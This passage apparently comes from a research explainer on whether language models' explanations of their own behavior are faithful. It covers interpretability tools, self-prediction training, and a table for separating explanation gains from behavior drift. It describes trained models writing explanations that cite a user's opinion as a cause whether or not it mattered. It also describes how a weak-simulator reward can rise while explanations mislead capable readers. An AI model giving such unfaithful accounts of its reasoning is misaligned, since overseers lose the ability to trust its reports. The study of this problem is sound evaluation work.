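None of the tools helped, and two made Gemini considerably worse. The tools often detected both the edited feature and the behavior, but almost never a connection between them. In a closer look at 479 effective edits, the natural-language autoencoder's output described one as causing the other in only three cases.

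The same kinds of tools have helped researchers find behavior deliberately trained into a model. Such behavior tends to show up as a concept that doesn't belong in the conversation, whereas the cause of an ordinary mistake is in the prompt, which the predictor already has.

Activations may still contain information about causes despite this result. Karvonen and colleagues let the tools read activations but not change them, because changing them would have come close to running the experiment itself. A tool could also describe the computation accurately without improving predictions that can already be made from the transcript. But for now, a developer can't settle doubts about an explanation just by checking it with one of these tools.

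### What training on these experiments taught

Karvonen and colleagues also used the experiments as training data. They trained Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-397B-A17B to read their own transcripts and answer yes or no to whether a particular edit would change their behavior. Both models improved on new investigations, including some based on simulated risky situations instead of ordinary conversations. Both came within 0.03 of the score of Claude Opus 4.8, which read the same transcripts.

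The training also carried over to planted cues, which it had not targeted. In one test, a user described a conflict and gave an opinion about who was in the wrong. Before training, Qwen3-8B always said that removing the opinion would change its verdict. After training, it said so in 82 percent of the cases where this was true and 9 percent of those where it wasn't. On exam questions with cues, it was still much worse at telling the two kinds of case apart, and the figures were 83 and 53 percent.

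Better predictions don't imply that the model was observing its own computation. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on claims about themselves and about each other. Each model predicted the other's behavior as well as the other model did, so both could have learned to do this from examples of behavior alone. Li and colleagues had found an advantage for self-prediction with the same two models in the narrower hint task. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that such effects may be fragile or appear only after a model has seen enough data to learn the general patterns of its behavior.

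On Qwen3-8B, a behavior anchor kept the model's ordinary responses almost unchanged but did not improve its predictions. This training therefore does not always cause large behavior drift.

Training on open-ended explanations worked less well. The models learned to write reports listing the causes of their behavior and the edits that would demonstrate them. On prompts with cues, the larger model's accuracy at saying whether the cue was responsible for the answer rose from 59 to 68 percent. The smaller model did not improve. In the test with users' opinions, it cited the opinion as a cause in 84 percent of the cases where the opinion mattered and 82 percent of those where it didn't, up from 1 percent of each. This would have looked like a large gain in candor if the test had included only influential cues.

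As mentioned earlier, these explanations helped weak simulators and misled strong ones. Karvonen and colleagues used five simulators, from Gemma 3 12B to Claude Opus 4.8, and the untrained models' explanations made no difference. A strong simulator could already predict well from the transcript, so relying on a confident but wrong claim could reduce its accuracy more.

A developer who used a weak simulator to compute the reward could therefore see the score rise while the explanations became more misleading to a capable reader. A difference in tasks may explain why Mayne and colleagues found positive results. It is probably easier to say which features of a patient's record matter than to explain a strange mistake in a long conversation.

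### Scoring old and new versions against each other

A developer can at least find out whether a higher score came from the explanations or the behavior, by scoring saved versions of each against the new ones, as in the 1,000-prompt example. The scorer and the prompts have to stay the same, and the prompts should include edited versions. With invented scores, the four pairings might give:

| | Old behavior | New behavior |
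|---|---|---|
| **Old explanations** | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| **New explanations** | 0.62 | 0.88 |

The usual comparison shows a gain of 0.28, from 0.60 to 0.88. Replacing only the explanations adds 0.02, and replacing only the behavior adds 0.25. The remaining 0.01 appears only when both are replaced. If that is split evenly between the two, the change in behavior accounts for 0.255, or 91 percent of the gain. The developer presumably wanted to improve the explanations, but the old ones would have scored almost as well as the new ones when paired with the new behavior.

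Published studies usually report only part of this table. Pres and colleagues compared old explanations with old behavior and new explanations with new behavior, while Guo and colleagues scored new explanations against both old and new behavior. Comparing old explanations with new behavior best shows whether behavior has moved toward the model's old explanations.

Sometimes neither change explains the gain by itself. If the two mixed pairings scored 0.55 and 0.58 but new explanations paired with new behavior scored 0.88, the new explanations would fit only the new behavior. This could happen if behavior drifted and explanations changed to match it, or if both changed together. The table can't show which changed first, but scoring versions saved during training might.

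Chain of thought can change the answer, so in this test the developer should let each version of the model answer with its own reasoning and give the swapped reasoning only to the scorer. With 1,000 prompts scored yes or no, a score of 0.60 has a standard error of about 0.015, so a rise of 0.02 could easily be chance. Several training runs would give a better idea of which differences are real.

Vague explanations can make this test misleading. If training replaced every rule with "be safe", the new explanations might score 0.90 against both old and new behavior, and the whole gain would appear to come from the change in explanations. To catch this, the developer can check how much the explanations improve a simulator's predictions over the no-explanation baseline, using both requests the model refuses and requests it answers. The developer can also score each explanation against behavior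 from an unrelated category, where a rule that fits everything will do almost as well.

A high score is also ambiguous when explanations from before training are paired with behavior from after it. The model may have started to act as it used to describe itself, or its behavior may have become so uniform that most explanations fit it. If a simulator that sees only the answers predicts more accurately than before, or if repeated answers to the same question vary less, the behavior has probably become easier to predict.

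All four scores cover only the prompts the developer chose. A model's explanations might mention the influence of a professor's opinion but omit the effect of a show's position on a list. The developer could test for this by keeping entire types of cue out of training, or by running a search like CHIVE's on both versions of the model.

Even with these additions, the developer would still be comparing outputs. Claude's account of carrying the one could fit both its old and new behavior on every sum in the test. To check the account, the developer would have to change the internal signal it is supposed to describe and see whether the account changes too, as Tang and colleagues did with single neurons.
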